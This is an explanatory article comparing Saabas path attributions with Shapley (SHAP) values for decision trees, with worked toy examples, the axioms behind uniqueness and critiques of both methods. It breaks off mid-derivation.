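# Shapley values and path-based attributions for decision trees: how they divide credit and how people do

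## Two ways to divide a tree's prediction among its features

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of tests. Each test checks one feature of the input, such as whether a patient has a fever, and sends the input down one of two branches. The branches end in leaves, and the number at the leaf the input reaches is the prediction. An attribution method takes one prediction and gives each feature a number, its share of the credit. For example, it could show a doctor how much of a patient's risk score of 80 came from the fever and how much from the cough.

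Path attributions, whose standard version is the Saabas value, calculate each feature's share of a prediction from the branches that the input took. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average what each feature adds over every order in which the features could become known. The two methods can give different shares for the same prediction, even in trees small enough to work through by hand.

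### A tree with two symptoms

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) includes one such tree, Model A, which predicts a patient's risk of some disease from two symptoms, fever and cough. The output is 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise.

```
fever?                    average 20
├── yes: cough?           average 40
│        ├── yes:  80
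│        └── no:    0
└── no:  cough?           average 0
         ├── yes:   0
         └── no:    0
```

The two leaves under the second test on the "no fever" side held small, slightly different values in the original tree. Lundberg and colleagues rounded both to 0 for clarity, which makes the test look pointless.

The averages in the diagram come from the training examples, the cases with known outcomes that software uses to build the tree. At each node, the software picks a test that separates high outcomes from low ones. In an ordinary regression tree (a tree that predicts a number), each leaf holds the mean outcome of the training examples that reached it. A node average is the same mean taken at any other node. If equal numbers of training examples reach each of Model A's four leaves, the average at the root, the top node, is (80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 20. The average is 40 among patients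 with a fever and 0 among patients without one.

The root average serves as the baseline: the output one should expect from the model before learning anything about the patient. For a patient with both symptoms the model outputs 80, so there are 60 points to divide. An additive attribution divides them into one number per feature, such that the baseline plus all the numbers gives the prediction back:

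$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$, $\phi_0$ is the baseline, $M$ is the number of features and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. This property, called local accuracy, is a weak constraint. With 60 points to divide between two features, attributions of 60 and 0 would satisfy it, and so would 100 and −40.

A single small tree may not need an attribution, because the path to its prediction already reads as a rule, such as "if fever and cough, predict 80." But practitioners mostly use ensembles, which combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the training data, considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. One of the models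 that Lundberg and colleagues explained had 1,000 trees of depth 10, and a full tree of that depth has 1,024 leaves. There is no obvious way to merge the rules from a thousand trees into one that a person could read.

Older methods measure a feature's importance to the model as a whole. They add up how much the feature's splits reduced the error in training (gain), count those splits, or shuffle the feature's values and measure how much worse the predictions become. Each method gives a feature one number for the whole dataset, which cannot be used to tell whether a fever raised or lowered a particular patient's score.

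### Following the path

The path method follows an input down the tree. Each node tests exactly one feature, so when the node average changes from one node to the next, the method credits the whole change to the feature that the upper node tested. For the patient with both symptoms, the average goes from 20 to 40 at the fever test and from 40 to 80 at the cough test, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40.

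In general, let the input pass through nodes $n_0, n_1, \dots, n_d$, from the root to a leaf, and let $a(n)$ be the average at node $n$. The Saabas value of feature $i$ is

$$s_i(x) = \sum_{k\,:\,n_k \text{ tests } i} \left[\, a(n_{k+1}) - a(n_k) \,\right]$$

If a feature is tested twice on the path, it is credited with the sum of both changes. Features that aren't tested on the path get 0, however much they matter elsewhere in the tree. The method always satisfies local accuracy, because the changes along the path add up to the leaf's value minus the root's. For a random forest, one averages the values over the trees, and for a boosted ensemble, one adds them. This takes little computation, since it requires only one walk down each tree.

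### Where the path method came from

The idea began in chemistry, where Kuz'min, Polishchuk and colleagues (2011), in *Interpretation of QSAR Models Based on Random Forest Methods*, wanted to know which parts of a molecule made a random forest predict high or low activity for it. QSAR stands for quantitative structure–activity relationship, the practice of predicting what a compound does from numerical descriptors of its structure. They presented the result as a complement to the shuffling measure of importance, which Leo Breiman had introduced along with random forests.

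Polishchuk (2024), looking back on the work, reasons that only one descriptor decides each split, so the difference between the mean activities of parent and child "can be considered as a predicted activity change caused by this descriptor". Polishchuk calls this difference a local increment. Where a descriptor counts a molecular fragment, chemists can spread its contribution evenly over the fragment's atoms to see which atoms raised the predicted activity and which lowered it. They can read the contributions much like the coefficients of a linear regression, except that the contributions change from compound to compound. The method is sensible, but this account offers no further justification for it and does not compare it with other ways of dividing credit.

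The 2011 method worked only for forests that predict numbers. Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, extended it to forests that predict classes. Class labels such as "versicolor" and "virginica", the two iris species in their example, cannot be subtracted from each other, so they took the node average to be the fraction of a node's training examples that belong to a given class.

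Their example uses ten flowers and a forest of two trees to show how a feature's contributions are added up when it is tested more than once. For the first flower, a versicolor, the first tree starts with a virginica fraction of 3/7, and a single test of petal length lowers it to 0. The second tree starts at 4/7. A test of petal length lowers the fraction to 1/4, a test of sepal width raises it to 1/2, and another test of petal length lowers it to 0. Adding up each feature's changes and averaging over the two trees gives −0.625 for petal length and +0.125 for sepal width. Added to the baseline of 0.5, these give 0, the forest's prediction for virginica.

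The sum is exact only because every leaf in this forest is pure, meaning that all its training examples belong to one class. Palczewska and colleagues state this condition. In the forests they describe, each tree votes for one class, so a leaf with a 70 per cent majority still counts as a whole vote, and the node averages don't add up to the vote tally. Implementations that average the trees' proportions instead of their votes avoid the problem.

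Ando Saabas came to the same idea independently and published it in a blog post, "Interpreting random forests". The GitHub page of *tree explainer*, a later implementation, dates the post to 19 October 2014 and lists it after the two academic papers. Readers asked for code, but scikit-learn, the standard machine-learning library for Python, did not at first expose the paths behind its predictions. In *Random forest interpretation with scikit-learn*, Saabas (2015) explains that a new version of the library stores the values of all nodes, and offers a package, treeinterpreter, that uses them. PyPI's *treeinterpreter* (2015) page dates the first release to July 2015. The package returns the prediction, the baseline (labelled "bias") and the contribution of each feature. The method came to be known by Saabas's name, although the chemists had published it three years before him.

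Researchers have used the method in applied work. *Machine Learning Reveals Missing Edges and Putative Interaction Mechanisms* (2018) applied local increments to forests that model microbial ecosystems, and *Assessment of Classification Models and Relevant Features on Nonalcoholic Steatohepatitis* (2021) used Saabas's decomposition to explain individual predictions about a liver disease.

Current software also still uses the method. ELI5, a Python package for explaining models, follows Saabas's post in its code for explaining predictions by XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library. The R package tree.interpreter, available on CRAN, cites the same post. XGBoost itself offers the method through the setting `approxcontrib`, which its R manual explains with a link to Saabas's post. According to XGBoost's *Prediction* page, this option runs only on ordinary processors, while the exact computation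 of Shapley values also runs on graphics cards. The developers are putting their effort into the exact computation, which they rewrote for release 3.3.0 (June 2026).

The Python package shap, which grew out of the work of Lundberg and colleagues, runs the Saabas method when a user sets `approximate=True`. The SHAP documentation warns that, unlike Shapley values, the results don't guarantee consistency (that a feature's share never falls when the model comes to rely on it more) and give too much weight to tests near the bottom of the tree. Both libraries treat the Saabas value as a rough, quick estimate of the Shapley value. This assumes that the Shapley value is the right answer, but Kuz'min and colleagues were not trying to approximate anything. Whether 20 and 40 is a bad estimate of 30 and 30 or a different and defensible answer depends on what an attribution is for.

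### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who studied games in which players earn something together and must then share it. Any group of players is a coalition. A value function $v$ assigns to each coalition $S$ the amount $v(S)$ that its members could earn without the others.

To carry this over to a prediction, one takes the features as the players. A coalition is then a set of features whose values are known, and $v(S)$ is what one takes the model to output when only those values are known. Lundberg and colleagues use the expected output given the known features. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A:

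- with nothing known, $v$ is 20, the baseline;
- with only the fever known, $v$ is 40, because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough;
- with only the cough known, $v$ is 40, for the same reason the other way round;
- with both known, $v$ is 80.

The third figure is not in the tree diagram because no node contains all the patients with a cough, regardless of fever. One has to compute it from both sides of the tree. The choice of how to fill in such unknowns matters when features are correlated, but in Model A the usual choices all give the same four numbers.

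If the features become known one at a time, we can credit each with the change in $v$ when it becomes known. These credits depend on the order in which the features become known.

| Order of arrival | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

The last row holds the Shapley values. With $M$ features there are $M!$ orders, and the definition is

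$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{\pi} \left[\, v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \,\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same set in front of $i$ and differ only in how they arrange its members, or the features that come after. Grouping those orders together gives the formula that most papers print:

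$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!} \left[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\right]$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, because the members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $i$ in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways. With two features, the fraction is 1/2 for both the empty set and the set that holds the other feature, which gives the average in the table.

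A SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) value is a Shapley value computed for a model's prediction with a stated value function. Grouping the orders by coalition greatly reduces the computation, since ten features have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 coalitions. But the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so a direct calculation is infeasible at a hundred features. For trees, a family of algorithms called TreeSHAP uses the tree's structure to compute the exact values quickly. Without it, comparing SHAP values with Saabas values would have little practical use.

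### Two answers for one patient

The first row of the table, fever and then cough, gives the Saabas division. In Model A, the path method uses only one order of arrival, the order in which the tree happens to test the features.

The two methods disagree only about how to divide the interaction between the symptoms. Each symptom on its own raises the expected risk by 20 points, from 20 to 40. If the effects added, both together would bring the risk to 60, but the model outputs 80. The remaining 20 points are the interaction, an effect of having both symptoms beyond their separate effects. The Saabas value gives all 20 to cough, the feature lower in the tree, while the Shapley value gives 10 to each symptom. If we change the leaves so that each symptom adds 40 points whether or not the other is present, the baseline becomes 40 and both methods give each symptom 20 points for the patient with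 both.

The two divisions also differ for three other kinds of patient for which the same tree makes predictions. These figures follow from the definitions above, with a baseline of 20 throughout.

| Patient | Output | Saabas: fever, cough | Shapley: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 20, 40 | 30, 30 |
| Fever only | 0 | 20, −40 | 10, −30 |
| Cough only | 0 | −20, 0 | −30, 10 |
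| Neither | 0 | −20, 0 | −10, −10 |

For the patient who has only a cough, the Saabas method gives the cough 0, because once the tree has found no fever the risk is 0 and the second test cannot change it. The Shapley value of the cough is +10, because a cough raises the expected risk when the fever is still unknown, and half of the orders put the cough first. A sensible person could give either answer. The patient with neither symptom is a harder case for the Saabas method. It gives all of the credit for the low score to the missing fever and none to the missing cough, even though fever and cough play exactly the same part in the rule "80 if both, otherwise 0".

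Every row of the table adds up correctly under both methods, so arithmetic can't decide between them. Lundberg and colleagues give two arguments for 30 and 30. The first is a theorem that, given a value function, only the Shapley value satisfies a certain short list of axioms. The second is a survey in which they showed Model A to 34 people and found that an equal split was the most common answer. The theorem is only as good an argument as its axioms, and the survey measures what people think, which a theorem cannot establish. This leaves three questions. By what standard is one division better than another? Which method meets that standard? And do people agree with it when they divide the credit themselves?

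## The axioms behind the Shapley value

The argument for 30 and 30 starts from what game theorists call axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable division of credit should meet, whatever the model. If only one method meets them all, anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the method, even if they have no opinion about how to divide credit between fever and cough. So it matters which axioms the proof uses.

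Five axioms come up often. In the table, $\phi_i(v)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ under the value function $v$, $N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any set of features without $i$ (or, for symmetry, without $i$ and $j$).

| Axiom | Condition | A division it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ | Fever 30 and cough 20, when there are 60 points to divide |
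| Missingness | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$ | 5 points for the patient's shoe size, which never changes the expected risk |
| Symmetry | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ | Fever 20 and cough 40 in Model A |
| Additivity | $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ | 50 points for fever in a sum of two trees that give it 30 and 5 |
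| Consistency | If $v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \ge v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$ | A smaller share for the cough after a revision that makes a cough add 10 more points in every case |

Game theorists know local accuracy as efficiency, missingness as the null-player axiom and consistency as monotonicity. Missingness has a weaker meaning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which required only that a feature absent from the input receive no credit. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) restated it as the condition in the table, which covers any feature with no effect on $v$ (a null feature).

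### Why only one division survives

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one method satisfies local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and additivity. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives the four axioms in their machine-learning form. The proof is short enough to follow on Model A, where $v$ is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when either one is known and 80 when both are known.

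We can build this value function from four pieces: 20 points that are always there, 20 that appear once the fever is known, 20 that appear once the cough is known, and 20 that appear only when both are known. In the fever piece, the cough is a null feature, so it gets nothing by missingness, and the fever gets all 20 points by local accuracy. The cough piece works the same way. In the joint piece, the two symptoms are interchangeable, so each gets 10 by symmetry. By additivity, we can sum the pieces, which gives each symptom 30 points.

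This works for any number of features. Every value function is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way, with one piece for each set $T$ of features, worth an amount $c_T$ that appears only when every member of $T$ is known. (To find $c_T$, start from the smallest sets and subtract from $v(T)$ the pieces of all the smaller sets inside $T$.) The axioms force an equal split of every piece:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

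The result is the same as the average over orders. In each order, the piece $c_T$ goes to the member of $T$ that arrives last, and each member is last in the same number of orders.

Without additivity, the remaining axioms allow other methods. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe one that gives null features 0 and splits the total equally among the rest. If one feature of a linear model adds 10 points to a prediction and another adds 2, each gets 6. This equal split is useless as an explanation. Although Kumar and colleagues criticize Shapley values, they concede that additivity seems necessary for additive models.

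In 1985 the game theorist H. Peyton Young showed that these other methods can be ruled out without additivity. As van Batenburg (2025) states the theorem in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, symmetry and consistency.

Consistency implies that a feature's attribution can depend only on its own marginal effects. If a feature has the same marginal effects in two models, we can apply the axiom in both directions, so the feature must get the same attribution in both. This rules out the equal split. If the second feature of the linear model changes from adding 2 points to subtracting 8, the first feature's share drops from 6 to 1, although its own effect is still 10. Together with local accuracy and symmetry, consistency also implies missingness. A null feature has the same marginal effects as it would in a model whose output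 never varies. In that model, local accuracy and symmetry give every feature 0, so the null feature must get 0 in the original model too.

### The 2017 theorem

Lundberg and Lee brought these results to machine learning. They defined a class of additive feature attribution methods, which explain a prediction as a baseline plus one number for each feature that is present. Six existing methods fit this form, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and DeepLIFT, designed for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee's first theorem is that the Shapley value is the only method in the class that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. The list omits symmetry, Young's remaining axiom, which they wrote was redundant in this setting. They concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

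The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is a method that adds the features in any fixed order, the same for every model, and credits each feature with the change in $v$ when it is added. The credits add up to the total, so local accuracy holds. A null feature changes nothing when added, so missingness holds. Each credit is one of the feature's marginal effects, so it can't fall if none of those effects falls, and consistency holds. But the method isn't the Shapley value, and it breaks symmetry. In van Batenburg's example, $v$ is 0 with nothing known, 1 with either feature known and 3 with both. The feature added first gets 1 and the other gets 2, but symmetry requires 1.5 each.

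Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, proves more generally that any weighted average over the orders satisfies Lundberg and Lee's conditions, as long as the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and stay the same for all models. Fisher and van Batenburg both trace the mistake to the argument around equation 9 of the 2017 paper's supplement, which swaps two features and assumes that their attributions swap too. Fisher identifies the hidden assumption as anonymity, the condition that the names of the features cannot affect the explanation. Anonymity is stronger than symmetry, the axiom that the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

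The repair is easy. Uniqueness needs either

- local accuracy, symmetry and consistency (Young), or
- local accuracy, symmetry, missingness and additivity (Shapley).

In Lundberg and Lee's setting, an input may lack some features, so the theorem must also keep missingness in its weaker sense, which gives absent features 0. Van Batenburg proves this corrected version. Lecture slides by Lee (2022) include symmetry among the axioms, but the 2019 paper on trees repeats the theorem without it.

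Fisher asks whether every solution that remains without symmetry is a weighted average over orders. A two-feature example shows that some are not. One rule credits the first feature with the larger of its two marginal effects and the second with the smaller of its two. The credits always add up to the total, a null feature gets 0, and neither credit can fall when the feature's marginal effects rise. But no fixed set of weights reproduces this rule, because it uses one order when the interaction is positive and the other when it is negative. Additivity excludes the rule, and local accuracy, missingness, additivity and consistency together leave exactly the weighted averages.

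Consistency alone therefore gives no reason to prefer 30 and 30 to 20 and 40, because the rule "fever first, in every model" is also consistent and produces 20 and 40. Only symmetry requires the 20 interaction points to be split equally.

### Reasons to give up symmetry

Symmetry is hard to object to in Shapley's setting because the order in which players join a team is usually arbitrary. Fisher points out that people often learn the features of a case in an order that isn't arbitrary. Doctors examine a sore arm before they X-ray it, and the examination may add nothing after the X-ray. In his hypothetical screening example, a fever raises the predicted probability of infection from 0.10 to 0.20 if the analyst learns of it first, but only from 0.96 to 0.99 after a positive swab. The Shapley value gives half of the total weight to orders in which the swab comes before the fever, even if no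 clinic collects the information in that order.

Frye and colleagues have a causal version of the argument. If one feature fully determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry forces them to share the credit, when one might want all of it to go to the cause. Their asymmetric Shapley values replace the equal weights with a chosen probability $w(\pi)$ for each order $\pi$:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi) \left[\, v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \,\right]$$

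Credit moves towards root causes if known causes always come before their effects in the orderings, and towards immediate causes if effects come first. A user who knows nothing about causes can weight all orderings equally, which gives the ordinary Shapley value.

They tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000. Age, sex, native country and race had to come before the other eight features, including education and marital status. Averaged over the dataset, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but, for the same network, the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric version credits it for what it reveals about them. Someone checking a model for discrimination could reasonably want either figure.

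Weighted Shapley values also relax symmetry, but they attach weights to features instead of orders. They split each joint piece $c_T$ among its features in proportion to those weights. If fever weighs twice as much as cough, the 20 joint points in Model A divide into 13.3 for fever and 6.7 for cough, and their attributions become 33.3 and 26.7. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, implements the causal approach by computing asymmetric Shapley values from a causal ordering that the user supplies.

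### Where Saabas values stand

The Saabas value satisfies local accuracy but, as Model A shows, fails symmetry. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) use the theorem to argue that Saabas values, which do not average over all orders, differ from SHAP values "and so must violate consistency". This conclusion does not follow, because attributions from a fixed order also differ from Shapley values and are still consistent.

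The conclusion is still correct. The Saabas value depends on the order of the tests in the tree, and that order can change when the model does. If we rebuild Model A with the cough test at the top, all four values of $v$ stay the same, and so does every marginal effect. Consistency therefore requires the same attributions as before, but the Saabas value of the cough drops from 40 to 20. The violation comes from the change of order between models, so a fixed order would not violate consistency.

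Lundberg and colleagues say that the Saabas value satisfies missingness, and a feature that the tree never tests does always get 0. If no path tests a feature twice, each node average is a value of $v$, so null features get 0 too. But if a path tests a feature more than once, a node average can differ from the corresponding value of $v$, and a null feature can get credit. An ensemble's Saabas values are defined as sums over its trees, so additivity holds across trees.

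| Method | Local accuracy | Missingness | Symmetry | Additivity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One order, fixed for all models | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equal split among non-null features | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Saabas value | yes | if no route repeats a feature | no | across trees | no |

### Do the axioms suit explanation at all?

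Kumar and colleagues accept that the Shapley value is unique. They doubt that its axioms have much to do with explaining a model.

One objection to the additivity axiom is that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. A game theory textbook calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Another criticism uses a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. The expected output is 0 until all the features are known, so the Shapley value splits the whole prediction equally. Each of the $d$ features gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. If two features have values 100 and 0.1, the output is 10 and each gets 5.

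Young's theorem greatly weakens the complaint about additivity, since anyone who accepts consistency and symmetry must also accept additivity. The product model is a harder case. A defender can say that 5 and 5 is right, because resetting either feature to its average would reduce the prediction to zero. But the equal shares don't show a user which change to the input would move the output most. Raising the 0.1 by one unit adds 100 to the output, while raising the 100 by one unit adds 0.1.

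They also object that Shapley values depend on what counts as a feature. Suppose a hospital records the cough in Model A twice, in two columns that always agree, and $v$ takes this correlation into account. Knowing one column is then as good as knowing both. The fever now comes first in a third of the orders instead of half, so its Shapley value rises from 30 to 33.3 and the two cough columns get 13.3 each, although the patient and the prediction are the same. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of the same model that reach different figures because one leaves out a column that duplicates a sensitive feature.

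Asymmetric weights can fix this if the copy comes last in every order, which restores the 30 and 30. If we require only that the original column come before its copy, the copy gets 0 but the fever stays at 33.3. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as a serious limitation, whereas Frye and colleagues built their method to use such knowledge.

The remaining objections concern what people want explanations for. Research on everyday explanation finds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. A SHAP value contrasts the prediction with the baseline, which may not correspond to any real case. In Model A, for example, the baseline is 20, but no patient scores 20. Choosing a more meaningful reference, such as a particular group of patients, can answer this objection. It changes the value function but not the axioms.

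People are also selective, and prefer causes that were necessary. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example of a beetle whose wings grow long only at certain temperatures and only if it carries at least one of two mutations. If it carries both, they argue, the temperature is the better explanation because neither mutation was necessary, and a method that divides the credit among all three doesn't reflect this. The Shapley value reflects it in part, giving the temperature 2/3 of the credit and each mutation 1/6 when this beetle is compared with one that has neither mutation and lives at the wrong temperature.

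Their last example concerns people who want to change their result. Let a score be $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population. The average score is 0. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ is +2. Raising $x$ would lower this person's score, since 2 is the maximum, but the person might take the positive value to mean that a higher $x$ would raise it. The example is sound but hardly specific to Shapley values. With a single feature, local accuracy alone determines the value of +2, and any path attribution gives it too. A person who wants to know what to change needs a different calculation, one that searches for changes that would work.

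In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. On that view, Kumar and colleagues have shown that the Shapley axioms address a narrower question than many users have in mind, but have not refuted the Shapley value.

### Credit for features that are logically irrelevant

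Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. For a given prediction, they consider the sets of feature values that guarantee it whatever the other features may be, and keep only the irreducible sets, from which no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible set and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and 0 to relevant ones, and can do both in the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for Boolean functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

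Model A already contains a mild case. For the patient with only a cough, the missing fever guarantees the output of 0, so the cough is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is +10, while its Saabas value is 0. A slightly different tree makes the problem much worse:

```
fever?                    average 30
├── yes:  20
└── no:  cough?           average 40
         ├── yes:   0
         └── no:   80
```

Suppose that half of the training patients have a fever, and that half of those with a fever and half of those without one have a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the output is 20, and the fever alone determines it. With only the fever known, $v$ is 20. With only the cough known, $v$ is (20 + 0) / 2 = 10. The fever therefore contributes −10 if it comes first and +10 if it comes second, which averages to 0. The cough contributes −20 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages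 to −10. So the Shapley value gives all of the credit to the cough, even though the cough made no difference to this patient's prediction.

The Saabas value is −10 for the fever and 0 for the cough, which agrees with the logic only by luck. For a patient in Model A with only a fever, the missing cough alone guarantees the output, so the fever is irrelevant. Yet the fever's Saabas value is 20, twice its Shapley value.

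A defender can reply that relevance concerns what guarantees the output, while a SHAP value measures how far the expected output moves as facts become known. In the small tree, learning of the cough first lowers the expected risk from 30 to 10. Missingness also requires only that a feature with no effect get 0, and the axioms don't imply that a feature with a value of 0 has no effect. The fever gets 0 because its two effects, −10 and +10, cancel.

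I think this reply succeeds as mathematics and is weaker as a defence of practice.

Huang and Marques-Silva worry that people will read a 0 as "this didn't matter" and look for the cause of a prediction in the wrong place. A chart of SHAP values doesn't show when two large effects have cancelled. In reply to critics, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that the failures also occur beyond Boolean examples, in regression models, including models whose output changes only gradually with the input and models that can be differentiated any number of times.

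*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the coalitions, arguing that some sets of features should not count in an explanation, even though every coalition is acceptable in a game. The early papers took this as a reason to abandon Shapley values. Later work from the same group repairs them by replacing the value function while keeping Shapley's formula.

A simple value function of this kind equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature never changes $v$, because if adding it to a set made that set guarantee the prediction, the feature would belong to some irreducible set and would be relevant. Adding a relevant feature raises $v$ from 0 to 1 for at least one set and never lowers it, so the feature's share is always positive. In the small tree, the fever gets 1 and the cough gets 0. For the patient with both symptoms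 in Model A, each symptom gets 1/2, which is the equal split again.

All five axioms still hold after this repair, because the Shapley value satisfies them under any value function. But the shares now add up to 1 instead of the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A doctor can see from them which symptoms determined the score, but no longer how many points each one added.

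## Why path attributions depend on the order of splits

The Saabas value depends on the order in which the tree tests the features, and nobody chose that order with attributions in mind. Tree-building software is greedy, meaning it picks the best test for each node without looking ahead, so a small change in the data or the model can rearrange the tests.

### One order out of many

Each node average is the expected output given the features that the path has tested so far. Lundberg and colleagues therefore write the Saabas value in terms of the value function:

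$$s_i(x) = \sum_{k\,:\,n_k \text{ tests } i} \left[\, v(A_k \cup \{i\}) - v(A_k) \,\right]$$

Here $A_k$ is the set of features that the tree tests above node $n_k$. If no route through the tree tests a feature twice, the sum has one term for each feature on the path. That term is the feature's marginal effect in an order that starts with the path's features, from top to bottom. The other features can follow in any order, because the path's features already determine the input's leaf and therefore the prediction.

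The same tree can test features in different orders for different inputs. For example, a tree might test fever first, then cough for patients with a fever, but age and then cough for patients without one. The Saabas value for cough then measures its effect given only fever for the first group, but given both fever and age for the second.

This is more complicated when a path tests the same feature more than once. Suppose a path tests whether a patient is over 40, then whether the patient has a cough, and then whether the patient is over 60. The formula treats age as known or unknown, so it assigns age's whole effect to the first test. Software that uses node averages gives age some credit at both tests and measures the effect of the cough among everyone over 40. The resulting values don't correspond to any order of whole features. With yes-or-no features, like the symptoms in the examples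 below, one test determines the feature's value, so this problem can't arise.

### Model B

Lundberg and colleagues built a second tree to show the effect of changing the order of splits. Model B follows the same rule as Model A but adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. Cough now matters more than fever, so the tree splits on cough first.

```
cough?                    average 25
├── yes: fever?           average 50
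│        ├── yes:  90
│        └── no:   10
└── no:  fever?           average 0
         ├── yes:   0
         └── no:    0
```

The pair of trees first appeared in a preprint by Lundberg and Lee (2017), *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, which also introduced the name "path methods" for techniques that look only at the splits along the path. As before, equal numbers of training examples reach each leaf. For a patient with both symptoms, the value functions of the two models are:

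| What we know | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Fever only | 40 | 45 |
| Cough only | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |

If the cough comes first, its marginal effect is 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B. If it comes second, its effect is 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B. Model B's extra 10 points for a cough raise the effect by only 5 because half of the patients have a cough, so the baseline already includes 5 of those points. The fever's marginal effect is the same in both models, 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second.

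Consistency therefore requires that the cough's attribution not fall and that the fever's stay the same. The Shapley values meet both requirements, with the cough's rising from 30 to 35 and the fever's staying at 30. But the cough's Saabas value falls from 40 to 25, and the fever's rises from 20 to 40.

We can separate the effect of the 10 points from the effect of the new order by building each model both ways. These are the Saabas values of the cough:

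| | Fever tested first | Cough tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 |
| Model B | 45 | 25 |

In either column, the cough's attribution rises by 5 points when Model A becomes Model B, as it should. Lundberg and colleagues compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differs in both the model and the order of splits. The attribution falls by 15 points between these cells because the change in model adds 5 and the change in order subtracts 20.

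Software that chooses splits greedily would produce this reversal. In Model A, testing either symptom at the root lowers the mean squared error by 400, so the two tie. In Model B, testing the cough lowers it by 625 and testing the fever by 400. Any addition to the cough's effect, however small, breaks the tie and moves the cough to the root, where the Saabas method gives it less credit. If a cough added 0.01 points instead of 10, its Saabas value would still drop from 40 to about 20.

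A defender of the path method can coherently answer that Models A and B are different trees, and that an attribution may reasonably describe how a particular tree produced its output. But this position means giving up comparisons of attributions between models, including between versions of the same model before and after retraining on new data.

### Which split gains

For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas method gives lower splits too much weight in Models A and B, as the SHAP documentation warns, but this isn't always true.

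The Shapley value splits each piece $c_T$ of a value function equally among the features in $T$. The Saabas value gives the whole piece to whichever of them the path tests last. The lower feature therefore gains from a joint piece that is positive and loses from one that is negative. With two features there is only one joint piece, the interaction:

$$c = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

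The lower feature's Saabas value is its Shapley value plus $c/2$, and the upper feature's is its Shapley value minus $c/2$.

The bias towards the bottom is strongest in rules that need many conditions at once. Take $k$ independent features, each present in half of all cases, and a tree that outputs $r$ if all of them are present and 0 otherwise (a $k$-way AND). For an input with all of them, the node average after $j$ tests is $r/2^{k-j}$, since the remaining $k-j$ features are all present with probability $1/2^{k-j}$. The $j$-th split therefore gets

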